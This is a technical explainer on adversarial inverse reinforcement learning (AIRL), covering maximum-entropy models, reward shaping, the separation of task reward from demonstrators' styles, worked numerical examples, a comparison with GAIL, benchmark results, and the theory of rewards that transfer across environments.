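# Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and the mixing of task reward with demonstrators' style

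## Rewards, demonstrations and demonstrators who differ in style

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they do. An engineer gathers examples of people doing a task well, such as driving a car or returning a table tennis ball, and a learning algorithm fits a reward function to them. The reward function gives every step a number, which is higher when the step serves the goal better. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL, a version for neural networks that trains the reward function to distinguish the expert's behaviour from an imitator's.

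People can do the same task well in different ways. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, ran AIRL on simulated experts with different habits. They found that the learned reward mixed the task's goal with the habits of some experts, which made it unreliable for evaluating the others. To address this, they learned the common goal and the personal preferences as separate functions.

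### States, actions and returns

Researchers usually state the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, the dynamics (the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action), a reward function and a discount factor. In one of the test tasks of Chen and colleagues, for example, a pole is hinged on a cart. The state is the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. The action is a push to the left or the right, and the dynamics follow the laws of physics. The reward is minus the size of the pole's angle from upright, so the highest possible reward at each step is zero.

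A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states visited and actions taken, and the return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return.

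Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for a policy with the highest expected return. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with recorded trajectories from a demonstrator, which can be a person or a policy, and searches for a reward that explains the demonstrator's behaviour.

One reason to learn rewards from demonstrations is that they are hard to write by hand. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed what a highway driver trades off (following distance, pedestrians, speed, lane choice and number of lane changes) and wrote that, although they could drive, they did not believe they could assign weights to these factors. They preferred learning a reward to copying a policy because an engineer can optimise the reward again when conditions change, while a copied policy covers only the conditions of the demonstrations.

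### The maximum-entropy model of an expert

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are related. The simplest is that demonstrators always act optimally, but real people make mistakes, and a single clumsy step can leave only trivial rewards under which all the recorded behaviour is optimal.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made optimality a matter of degree. In their model the probability of a trajectory τ rises exponentially with its total reward R(τ):

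p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one more unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.72 times as likely. The exponential comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce a driver's average mileage on each type of road and average number of left turns. Ziebart and colleagues chose the most spread-out one because any other would build in preferences that the data don't support.

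They tested the model on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles of driving. On held-out trips, the model's most probable route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model based on expected travel times. They fitted one set of weights to all 25 drivers, and so treated differences in the drivers' preferences as noise.

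AIRL rests on a step-by-step form of the same idea, maximum causal entropy. The demonstrator maximises expected return plus a bonus at every step for the entropy of the policy in the current state:

E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

The entropy H is zero when the policy always takes the same action in that state, and largest when all actions are equally likely. A demonstrator who always took the best action would earn no entropy bonus, so the optimal policy under this objective is random. It takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q, the "soft" value of an action, is the immediate reward plus the rewards and entropy bonuses expected later. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this is useful in practice because the model can treat a demonstrator's poor actions as random mistakes and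 gives every set of demonstrations a nonzero probability.

An example from Ziebart and colleagues shows why future entropy belongs in Q. Three equally good roads lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. If drivers considered only the best reward available after each turn, they would split evenly at the first fork, and the separate road would get half the traffic. With the entropy bonus, the shared stretch has a value log 2 higher than the separate road, because drivers who take it can still choose between two equally good roads. They therefore take the shared stretch twice as often as the separate road, and each of the three roads gets a third of the traffic.

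The formula for p(τ) is exact only when the dynamics are deterministic. When they are stochastic, the formula must also include the transition probabilities, and the entropy must cover only the demonstrator's choices. Otherwise, as Gleave and Toyer show, the model is biased towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

Under this model, IRL uses maximum likelihood to find the reward that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. The likelihood includes Z, a sum over every possible trajectory, which is hard to compute. AIRL avoids computing it directly by training a policy alongside the reward.

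Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that the standard models of behaviour all assume people are noisily optimal, and that human data differ observably from data generated under that assumption. In their analysis, the maximum-causal-entropy model is robust to more error than the strict-optimality model, but none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. A demonstrator's style is another way for the model to be wrong, because habits don't average out over many demonstrations as random mistakes do.

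### Many rewards for one behaviour

Even a perfect record of behaviour does not determine a single reward, because a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. Ng and Russell (2000) called this degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The set includes the reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. In the maximum-entropy model, any pattern in the observed behaviour is evidence against the zero reward, because a demonstrator with that reward would maximise only entropy and so act at random.

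Shaping is harder to remove. It adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward of each step, where Φ can be any function of the state. If Φ is 10 when the pole is upright and 0 otherwise, and γ = 0.9, a step that brings the pole upright earns 9 extra points. If the next step tips it over again, that step loses 10 points, which are worth 9 after one step of discounting, so the gain and loss cancel. If the pole stays upright instead, every further step loses 1 point, and over an endless run these losses also add up to 9 after discounting. Along any trajectory, the additions sum to −Φ(starting state) plus a term for the final state that vanishes in a long run. The demonstrator cannot influence the starting state, so the ranking of policies does not change. The maximum-entropy probabilities do not change either, because all trajectories from the same start shift by the same amount, which cancels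 when dividing by Z.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping preserves the optimal policy and that, without further knowledge of the MDP, the only other change guaranteed to do so is multiplying the reward by a positive number. Fu and colleagues concluded that an IRL algorithm cannot use demonstrations from an optimal agent to distinguish a reward from its shaped versions, unless the designer restricts the kind of reward it may learn. This ambiguity does not harm the resulting policy while the environment stays the same, but if the dynamics change, these rewards can lead to different policies.

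Gleave and Toyer note that two rewards may agree in every state the demonstrators visited but differ in other states, and this difference can change which policy is best.

Much of this is tolerable for someone who only wants a good policy. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm finds a policy that performs about as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, and said that it may never recover that reward. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) still score the policy and the reward separately, measuring how closely the new policy's trajectories match the expert's and how large the error in the reward is. They also extended the theory of which rewards are identifiable from finite to continuous state and action spaces. An engineer who means to use the reward to judge other people's performance needs the reward itself to be right,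 which good imitation does not prove.

### One task, several strategies

The discussion so far has covered one demonstrator with one reward. When several people demonstrate the same task, a different ambiguity arises, because each may also be pursuing something else. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work on airline pilots who all flew the same prescribed flight plan. The pilots differed so much that it was more practical to learn from a single trajectory and discard the rest.

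Abbeel and Ng had already dealt with a milder version of the style problem. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm learned a separate set of weights for each. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the "nice" style and +0.234 for the "nasty" style, in which the driver tried to hit other cars. Separate rewards are enough if the aim is to reproduce each style, but they don't separate the task's contribution to the reward from the style's. The nice and nasty styles also hardly shared a task.

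Tennis is the illustration that Chen and colleagues use. All players want to win, but one rushes to the net behind the serve and another stays back and counter-punches. They write the reward that demonstrator i pursues as a sum:

R_i = R0 + α_i S_i

R0 is the task reward, which all the demonstrators share. In tennis, it is the reward for winning. S_i is the strategy-only reward, which expresses the preferences of one strategy. A strategy is a consistent way of doing the task, such as serve-and-volley. α_i is the weight on S_i. The demonstrator's behaviour reflects the sum, R_i, which is called the strategy-combined reward.

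Chen and colleagues defend the sum partly by precedent, since engineers often build rewards by addition. The usual reward for the "hopper", a simulated one-legged robot, adds up forward speed, a bonus for staying alive and a penalty on effort. But the sum alone does not determine which part of the reward is task and which is style. S_i may be any function of state and action, so one can add an arbitrary function to R0, subtract it from every α_i S_i, and leave each R_i unchanged. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues assume that expert demonstrators put the task first, so that every demonstration is at least near-optimal by R0 whatever its style. This assumption is plausible for professionals at work, but less so for a beginner or for anyone who values style over the result.

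*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) also starts from drivers who range from aggressive to cautious, but its drivers share a set of forbidden states, such as places beyond the edge of the lane, and each has their own reward weights. This suits tasks whose common core is a list of prohibitions, but it provides no shared R0 for judging whether one permitted drive is better than another.

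### The four-position example

A toy version of the pole task is small enough to work out by hand. The demonstrator makes one decision, which is whether to leave the pole leaning Left, upright (Centre), leaning Right, or Fallen. The task reward is 0 for Centre, −1 for either lean and −4 for a fall. The two demonstrators are modelled on two of the strategies in the pole experiment of Chen and colleagues, one that kept the pole tilted left and one that kept it tilted right. The left-leaner has a strategy-only reward of 2 at Left, and the right-leaner has 2 at Right. Both have 0 elsewhere, and α is 1 for both.

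| | Left | Centre | Right | Fallen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward, R0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Left-leaner's combined reward | 1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Right-leaner's combined reward | −1 | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| Left-leaner's choice probability | 0.662 | 0.244 | 0.090 | 0.004 |
| Right-leaner's choice probability | 0.090 | 0.244 | 0.662 | 0.004 |

With only one decision, there are no future rewards to consider, so the maximum-entropy policy takes each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. For the left-leaner, the exponentials of 1, 0, −1 and −4 are 2.718, 1, 0.368 and 0.018. Dividing each by their total, 4.104, gives the probabilities in the table. The right-leaner's probabilities are the same with Left and Right swapped. A demonstrator who cared only about R0 would choose Centre with probability 0.570, each lean with probability 0.210, and a fall with probability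 0.010.

The bonus of 2 is deliberately large. It outweighs the 1 point lost for a lean but not the 4 points lost for a fall, so the leaners only partly fit the assumption that the task comes first. Each leaner keeps the pole from falling more than 99% of the time, but leaves it upright, where the task reward is highest, only about a quarter of the time.

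## Training the reward and the policy against each other

The sum Z in the maximum-likelihood objective has only four terms in the four-position example, but nobody can list all the trajectories of a real pole on a cart. AIRL replaces the sum with a classification problem. A network called the discriminator learns to tell demonstrated steps from the policy's steps, while the policy learns to produce steps that the discriminator classifies as demonstrated. The learned reward is one term in the discriminator's formula.

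### From whole trajectories to single steps

The scheme comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), a way of training models that produce images or other data. A generator produces samples, and a discriminator outputs the probability D that a sample came from the real data. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p is the probability density of the real data and q that of the generator. An ordinary GAN learns the whole fraction with one unrestricted network. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, considered generators whose density q a program can compute, such as a policy with known action probabilities. They filled in q and let the network learn only p, for which they used the maximum-entropy model of a demonstrator:

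D(τ) = (exp(R(τ)) / Z) / (exp(R(τ)) / Z + q(τ))

They proved that training this discriminator is equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL. Z becomes a trainable parameter, and the value that minimises the discriminator's loss is an importance-sampling estimate of the true sum of exp(R(τ)) over all trajectories. Importance sampling draws a sample of trajectories, divides each one's exp(R(τ)) by the probability of drawing it, and averages the results. With this value of Z, the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward equals the gradient of the maximum-likelihood objective.

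Importance sampling can have high variance. If the policy seldom produces a high-reward trajectory, that trajectory gets an enormous weight when it does appear, and the estimate swings from sample to sample. Mixing demonstrations into the sample reduces this problem. Fu and colleagues were the first to test the method, which they named GAN-GCL because it is equivalent to an earlier algorithm, guided cost learning. It learned very poorly, and they found that a discriminator trained on whole trajectories easily overfits and gives the policy little useful guidance.

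Their alternative was to classify single steps:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

Here f is the learned function and π(a|s) is the current policy's probability of the action. In the full version of AIRL, f also depends on the next state and consists of a reward term and a shaping term.

The single-step formula comes from the log-odds of the trajectory version, log(D / (1 − D)). The probabilities of the starting state and of the transitions appear in both p and q, so they cancel. This leaves the sum of f − log π over the trajectory's steps, plus a constant, and AIRL uses one term of this sum for each step. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, points out that this is not an exact derivation, because a true classifier for single steps would have to account for all the times and histories that can lead to a step. The single-step version is justified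 because it gives the right gradient for the reward and the right objective for the policy.

The four-position example shows what the π term does. Suppose the left-leaner is the only demonstrator and the policy starts by choosing each position with probability 0.25.

| | Left | Centre | Right | Fallen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaner's choice probability | 0.662 | 0.244 | 0.090 | 0.004 |
| Best D against the random policy | 0.726 | 0.494 | 0.264 | 0.018 |
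| Log-odds of D | 0.974 | −0.026 | −1.026 | −4.026 |
| f, the log-odds plus log π | −0.412 | −1.412 | −2.412 | −5.412 |
| Best D once the policy matches | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| f once the policy matches | −0.412 | −1.412 | −2.412 | −5.412 |

The left-leaner's combined reward was 1, 0, −1 and −4. Each value of f is that reward minus 1.412, so f is correct up to a constant. As the policy improves, D changes but f does not, because the formula accounts for how often the policy takes each action.

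### The loss and the training loop

The discriminator minimises the usual cross-entropy loss of a two-class classifier:

L = −E_demo[ log D(s, a) ] − E_π[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ]

The first average is over demonstrated steps and the second is over the policy's steps. The loss is small when D is close to 1 on the demonstrated steps and close to 0 on the policy's. A gradient step raises f on the demonstrated steps and lowers it on a weighted mixture of demonstrated steps and the policy's steps. Fu and colleagues showed that this gradient matches the maximum-likelihood gradient if the policy is already optimal for the current f.

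Chen and colleagues misprint the second term of this loss as 1 − log D, instead of log(1 − D), when they introduce AIRL. With the printed version, the loss could fall without limit as D approached zero on any step that the policy takes more often than the demonstrators. Once the policy matched the demonstrators, the two averages of log D would cancel, so every discriminator would have the same loss. The paper gives the correct term later, in the objective for their own method.

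The training loop of Fu and colleagues has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Train the discriminator to separate the demonstrated steps from the recorded ones.
3. Set the reward for each step to log D − log(1 − D).
4. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement learning method, then return to the first step.

Many earlier IRL algorithms solved a full reinforcement learning problem every time the reward changed, which took a lot of computation. AIRL instead improves the policy only a little in each round. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a statistical reason why the approach also handles complex tasks, which is that the discriminator automatically selects the features of behaviour that best distinguish real from simulated data, so an engineer need not choose them in advance. *Integrating AIRL-Based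 Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) still uses AIRL's cross-entropy loss and alternating updates.

### What the policy maximises

The policy's reward simplifies because D and 1 − D have the same denominator:

log D − log(1 − D) = log(exp f(s, a)) − log π(a|s) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s)

The average of −log π(a|s) over the policy's own actions is the entropy of the policy in that state. Summing over a trajectory therefore gives

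E_π[ Σ ( f(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ) ) ] = E_π[ Σ ( f(sₜ, aₜ) + H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

This is the maximum-causal-entropy objective from the previous section with f in place of the reward. Fu and colleagues left out discounting to keep the derivation simple.

In the four-position example, a policy that maximised f alone would always choose Left, which the left-leaner does only about two-thirds of the time. Adding the entropy term makes the policy choose each option with probability proportional to exp f, which reproduces the left-leaner's probabilities. Chen and colleagues describe the policy as maximising f alone, which is equivalent if the reinforcement learning algorithm itself adds the entropy bonus with a weight of one.

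Anyone implementing these formulas should also check their signs. In Finn and colleagues' paper, the generator minimises the loss log(1 − D) − log D. Fu and colleagues' background section gives the same expression as a reward to maximise, which would drive the policy away from the demonstrations, but their algorithm and appendix have the correct sign.

### What the reward contains at the optimum

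Suppose that the policy has come to match the demonstrator's policy, π_E. Demonstrated and generated steps are then equally common everywhere, so the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for every step. Setting D = 1/2 in the single-step formula gives exp f = π_E. In the maximum-entropy model, π_E(a|s) is exp(Q(s, a)) divided by the sum of such terms over all actions. The logarithm of that sum is the soft value of the state, V(s), so

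f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = A(s, a)

A is the soft advantage, which measures how much an action's value exceeds the value of the state it is taken in. In the four-position example, V is 1.412, the constant difference between f and the left-leaner's reward.

In a task with more than one decision, Q also includes later rewards, so the advantage shows that the demonstrator favoured an action, but not whether the action brought reward immediately or led to a better state. Kang adds that the advantage contains no new information, since it is just the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities, which a statistician could estimate without adversarial training. AIRL has to restrict the form of f to get a reward from the advantage.

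Before the optimum, f also depends on the policy in training. The best discriminator compares how often the demonstrator and the policy produce each pair of state and action. This frequency is the frequency of the state, ρ(s), times the probability of the action, so the best f at any point in training is

f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + log( ρ_E(s) / ρ_π(s) )

The second term disappears only when the policy visits each state as often as the demonstrator does. If a half-trained policy drops the pole more often than the demonstrator, f will be lower than the advantage in states where the pole has fallen. A reward saved before training finishes therefore partly reflects the weaknesses of the policy at that point.

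### Why GAIL leaves no reward behind

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, the closest relative of AIRL, as a way to learn a policy directly. Like AIRL, GAIL alternates between training a discriminator and training a policy, but its discriminator is an unrestricted network with no separate term for π. (Ho and Ermon's D is high for the policy's steps, the reverse of AIRL's convention.) GAIL trains the policy to match the expert's occupancy measure, which is how often each state-action pair occurs. It measures the mismatch by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and never exceeds log 2.

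GAIL imitated experts well when Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks. On the humanoid task, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions by supervised learning, never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Small errors in a cloned policy can lead it into states that the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes larger errors.

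At GAIL's optimum, the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every state and action. A new policy trained on that output would receive the same reward for dropping the pole as for balancing it. Users therefore keep the policy and discard the discriminator. AIRL's discriminator also ends at 1/2 everywhere, but its formula keeps the policy π separate from the learned function f, so f still differs between actions.

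AIRL's advantage over GAIL in recovering a reward is smaller when f is unrestricted. In that case f equals log π_E at the optimum, and anyone with a trained GAIL policy could also compute the log of its action probabilities. AIRL's claim to recover a reward that is useful elsewhere therefore depends on how f is restricted.

### Where the proof's assumptions fail

The proof assumes that there is enough data to know how often the demonstrator takes each step, that the discriminator can represent the best classifier, that training reaches the optimum, and that the demonstrations come from one stochastic policy that follows the maximum-entropy model.

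A small simulated problem can come close to these conditions. The *AIRL* page of the Python package econirl reports a test with 16 states, 4 actions, known dynamics and 24,000 observations. After 150 rounds, the learned policy was almost identical to the true one, with a total variation distance of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The normalised error in the reward was about 0.10. The two numbers are on different scales, but they show that the reward can still have a measurable error when the imitation is nearly perfect.

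Realistic tasks provide far less data. Ho and Ermon note that, in a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in a finite set of demonstrations. A policy that matched the recorded frequencies exactly could never do anything the expert didn't do in the recordings. A flexible discriminator can also memorise the demonstrations. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents to compare over 50 design choices. Discriminators trained on human demonstrations benefited more from regularisation, which limits overfitting, and worked better with smaller networks. Orsini and colleagues suspected that human idiosyncrasies are easier to overfit than those of a trained policy, which would be a concern for anyone who wants a reward free of personal style.

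Training may also fail to converge. Fu and colleagues observed that the reward can "forget" the signal that trained earlier versions of the policy. The reward at the end of training explains behaviour close to the current policy's, but a new policy may struggle to learn from it from scratch. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) cite the instability of adversarial training as one reason GAIL is hard to apply. After comparing a range of algorithms in the same setup, they mainly recommended considering non-adversarial methods.

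People also depart from the assumed policy. A demonstrator who always takes the same action in a state gives every other action a probability of zero, and no finite f can equal the logarithm of zero. Orsini and colleagues describe human demonstrators who pause before acting, so in some states doing nothing is very likely and the useful action is rare. People's actions may also depend on what they did earlier, not just on the current state. When several people demonstrate the task, there may be no single policy or reward behind the data.

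*Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) also warns that adversarial training alone does not guarantee that the learned reward will agree with the true one. It adds a supervised loss to the discriminator's usual loss, but sets its weight to zero when the true rewards are unavailable, which leaves the same discriminator loss as in ordinary AIRL. This is the usual situation, because engineers usually turn to IRL when they lack the true reward.

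### The 2017 imitation benchmark

Fu and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated control tasks: swinging a pendulum upright, making a four-legged "ant" run, making a jointed body swim, and making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run. They trained an expert on each task's true reward, recorded 50 demonstrations and hid the reward from the imitation algorithms. The scores are the policies' average returns under the true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

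| Task | Expert | AIRL | AIRL, state-only reward | GAIL | GAN-GCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −179.6 | −204.7 | −221.5 | −226.0 | −261.5 |
| Ant | 1537.9 | 1238.6 | 1089.3 | 1358.7 | 460.6 |
| Swimmer | 141.1 | 139.1 | 136.4 | 140.2 | −10.6 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1811.2 | 1839.8 | 891.9 | 1642.8 | −670.7 |

The results support the move from trajectories to single steps. GAN-GCL came close to the other methods only on the pendulum, and on Swimmer it did barely better than a random policy, which scored −11.5.

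Fu and colleagues called the difference between AIRL and GAIL negligible, and took this as evidence against the belief that imitating by learning a reward is less efficient than learning a policy directly. GAIL was ahead by 120 points on Ant, about 8% of the expert's score, and AIRL was ahead by 197 points on Half-Cheetah, about 11%. With five runs and no error bars, these gaps are weak evidence of which method is better. Fu and colleagues also wrote that both methods came close to the best possible result on every task, which fits Swimmer better than Ant, where AIRL reached 81% of the expert's score.

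In the main AIRL entry, the reward depends on both state and action. Restricting it to the state lowered the score slightly on Swimmer and by 12% on Ant, but halved it on Half-Cheetah, from 1839.8 to 891.9. A state-only reward can score an action only through the states it leads to, which may be a greater handicap on Half-Cheetah than on the other tasks. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the form of reward that imitates best in AIRL differs from the form that transfers best to a changed environment. Choosing the form by its imitation score could therefore produce a reward that is less useful in a changed environment.

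The benchmark also doesn't test whether the reward is accurate, because it scores the policy in the environment where the demonstrations were made. Fu and colleagues compared this to "testing on the training set". Each task had only one expert, itself a trained policy, so the results don't show how the method would handle people with different styles.

### Practical choices

Fu and colleagues trained the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. Each update used 10,000 steps of experience, or 2,000 for the pendulum. Small updates suit AIRL because the policy's reward includes −log π and so changes whenever the policy does. In the four-position example, Left has the highest log-odds against the random policy. An algorithm that maximised those log-odds as a fixed reward would always choose Left, which is more often than the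 demonstrator does.

To reduce forgetting, Fu and colleagues trained the discriminator on policy samples from the current and previous 20 iterations. Orsini and colleagues likewise got the best results by drawing the policy's steps from as large a store of past experience as possible. In their study, algorithms that learn from stored experience, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), needed far fewer environment steps than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns mostly from fresh experience.

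Orsini and colleagues found that AIRL's log π term significantly hurt performance, mainly because it worked badly with SAC. This is probably because SAC's stored steps came from many earlier policies, while the term uses the current policy's probabilities. Finn and colleagues had suggested using a mixture of the past policies' probabilities for old samples. The algorithm can also affect the learned reward. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that rewards learned with PPO worked well in changed environments, while those learned with SAC worked poorly. It recommends learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC.

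The source of the demonstrations also matters. Orsini and colleagues found that AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), worked best with demonstrations from trained policies. A reward associated with GAIL, −log(1 − D), did better on two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail. They suggest this is because AIRL's reward penalises the policy without limit for doing things the expert never does, while GAIL's penalty is bounded. A robot may be unable to match a person's movements exactly, so an unlimited penalty could be too strict. Two tasks are thin evidence, but they are closer than the 2017 benchmark to what an engineer faces when training a policy on human demonstrations.

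The discriminator can also learn too fast for the policy to keep up. Orsini and colleagues found that, without regularisation, the best learning rate for the discriminator was roughly 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Regularisation mattered most on the harder tasks. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the network's output can change, worked best overall, but the standard techniques of dropout and weight decay were nearly as good.

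In *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, the Python library imitation requires a stochastic expert and a learning policy that can report the log-probability of its actions, because the formula uses log π. By default, it updates the discriminator twice per round and rejects trajectories of different lengths. Rejecting these trajectories guards against misleading success. For example, if an episode ends when a pole falls, any reward that is always positive will teach the policy to keep the pole up, whatever the demonstrations show. Orsini and colleagues saw this effect with the reward −log(1 − D), which is always positive. It clearly outperformed other rewards on tasks with episodes of varying length, but its advantage disappeared when they corrected for the early endings.

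The library's worked example, a version of the pole task, uses 60 expert episodes, PPO as the learning algorithm and 16 discriminator updates per round. A comment in the code recommends two million environment steps to match the expert.

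## Choosing a reward form that survives a change in the environment

When f is unrestricted, AIRL learns an advantage, which is enough for imitation. But an engineer may want to reuse the reward for a robot with a different body, or in a building with different walls, where the same action can have a different result. Fu and colleagues restricted the form of f so that the reward would still favour the right behaviour after such a change.

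### How a reward gets tied to its environment

A learned reward that is entangled with the dynamics contains shaping that is right only for the training environment. For example, with γ = 1, an agent starts in state s and can move left to x or right to y. The episode ends one step later. The true reward is 0 for moving left, 1 for moving right and 0 for the last step. The shaping potential Φ is 2 at x and 0 everywhere else, so the shaped reward is 2 for moving left, 1 for moving right and −2 for leaving x.

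| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| True return, before and after the swap | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped return in the training environment | 2 − 2 = 0 | 1 |
| Shaped return after the swap | 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

In the training environment, the bonus for moving left and the penalty for leaving x cancel, so both rewards favour right. Suppose someone swaps the destinations, so that left leads to y and right leads to x. An agent that moves left keeps the bonus, and an agent that moves right incurs the penalty without having received the bonus. The shaped reward now favours left, while the true reward still favours right.

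The problem arises because the shaping is attached to the action. If the reward depended on the state the agent actually reached, then after the swap moving left would earn 0, while moving right would earn 1 + 2 = 3 and then lose 2, so moving right would still be best. Shaping that uses the actual next state doesn't change which behavior is best in any environment, and some measures of distance between rewards are designed to be unaffected by it.

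AIRL's unrestricted f attaches the shaping to the action. For a true reward r(s) and deterministic dynamics in which action a leads from s to T(s, a), the advantage is

A(s, a) = r(s) + γV(T(s, a)) − V(s)

This is the true reward plus a shaping term that uses the value function V as its potential. The formula contains T, the transition function of the training environment, so in a new environment the agent still earns reward based on where its actions would have led in the training environment.

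### Separate terms for reward and shaping

AIRL's remedy is to build f from two learned functions, g for the reward and h for the shaping:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here s′ is the next state. The discriminator keeps the formula from the previous section, with this f in place of the unrestricted one, and training adjusts g and h together. Since g depends only on the current state, it has the same value for every action, so any preference between actions has to come from h, through the states they lead to. If g could also depend on the action, it could equal the whole advantage with h at zero, and the discriminator would classify the steps just as well.

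After training, the engineer can discard h and train a new policy on g in the new environment. Keeping h would add only harmless shaping, which may change how fast the policy learns.

The ideal result is that g equals the true reward and h equals the value function. Fu and colleagues proved that AIRL reaches this result, up to added constants, when the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward is state-only and training finds the best f. In that case f equals the advantage, so

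g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

for every possible step from s to s′. The terms in s′ must match apart from a constant, which gives h = V + constant, and the terms in s then give g = r + constant. This last step needs a further condition on the environment, called decomposability.

### The first theorem and linked states

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, for a given set of environments, if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward in each of them. Their first theorem shows that a reward learned from demonstrations in one environment is disentangled for all dynamics if the true and learned rewards are both state-only, the two rewards have the same optimal policy in that environment, and the environment is decomposable.

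Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If s₁ is linked to s₂ and s₂ to s₃, then s₁ is also linked to s₃. An environment is decomposable if every state is linked to every other.

The proof starts from the fact that two rewards with the same maximum-entropy policy have soft action values that differ only by some function of the state, k(s). Putting this into the equation for Q gives

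r′(s) = r(s) + γE[k(s′)] − k(s)

where r′ is the learned reward and r the true one. Neither reward depends on the action, so the expected value of k(s′) must be the same whichever action the agent takes. If one action leads to A and another to B, then k(A) = k(B). The links extend this equality to every state, so k is a constant and r′ differs from r only by a constant.

The three-state example that Fu and colleagues use for their second theorem also shows why the links matter. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. From A and B, the only move is back to S. The true reward is 0 in S, 1 in A and −1 in B, and γ = 1, so the best policy alternates between S and A. A and B are linked because S leads to both. S is not linked to either of them because no state leads both to S and to somewhere else.

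AIRL could therefore learn a reward of 3 in S, −2 in A and −4 in B. A round trip through A still earns 1 and a round trip through B still earns −1, so no demonstration in this environment could reveal the error. But in a new environment where the agent can stay in S, it would never leave, because the learned reward gives it 3 for every step there, while the true reward gives nothing. If the demonstrator had been able to stay in S during training, S would have been linked to A and B, and AIRL could not have made this mistake. Fu and colleagues note more generally that an environment in which every state can eventually reach every other becomes decomposable if the agent can also stay put in each state.

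### Why the reward should not depend on the action

The second theorem states the converse, that if the true reward is state-only, a learned reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must also be state-only. The proof uses the same three states. Shaping with a potential of 1 at A, −1 at B and 0 at S moves the reward one step earlier, so the agent receives 1 for action a, −1 for action b and 0 for returning to S. The best policy is still to choose a. If the environment changes so that a leads to B and b leads to A, an agent with the shaped reward keeps choosing a and loses a point of true reward on every round trip.

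As worded, the theorem is too strong because it also rules out rewards that depend on the next state. The true reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on the next state, yet it gives the right optimal policy in every environment. The theorem does hold for rewards that depend on the state and the action. In an environment where all actions from a state have the same result, such a reward still favors some of them, which a state-only reward would not.

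### Limits of the guarantee

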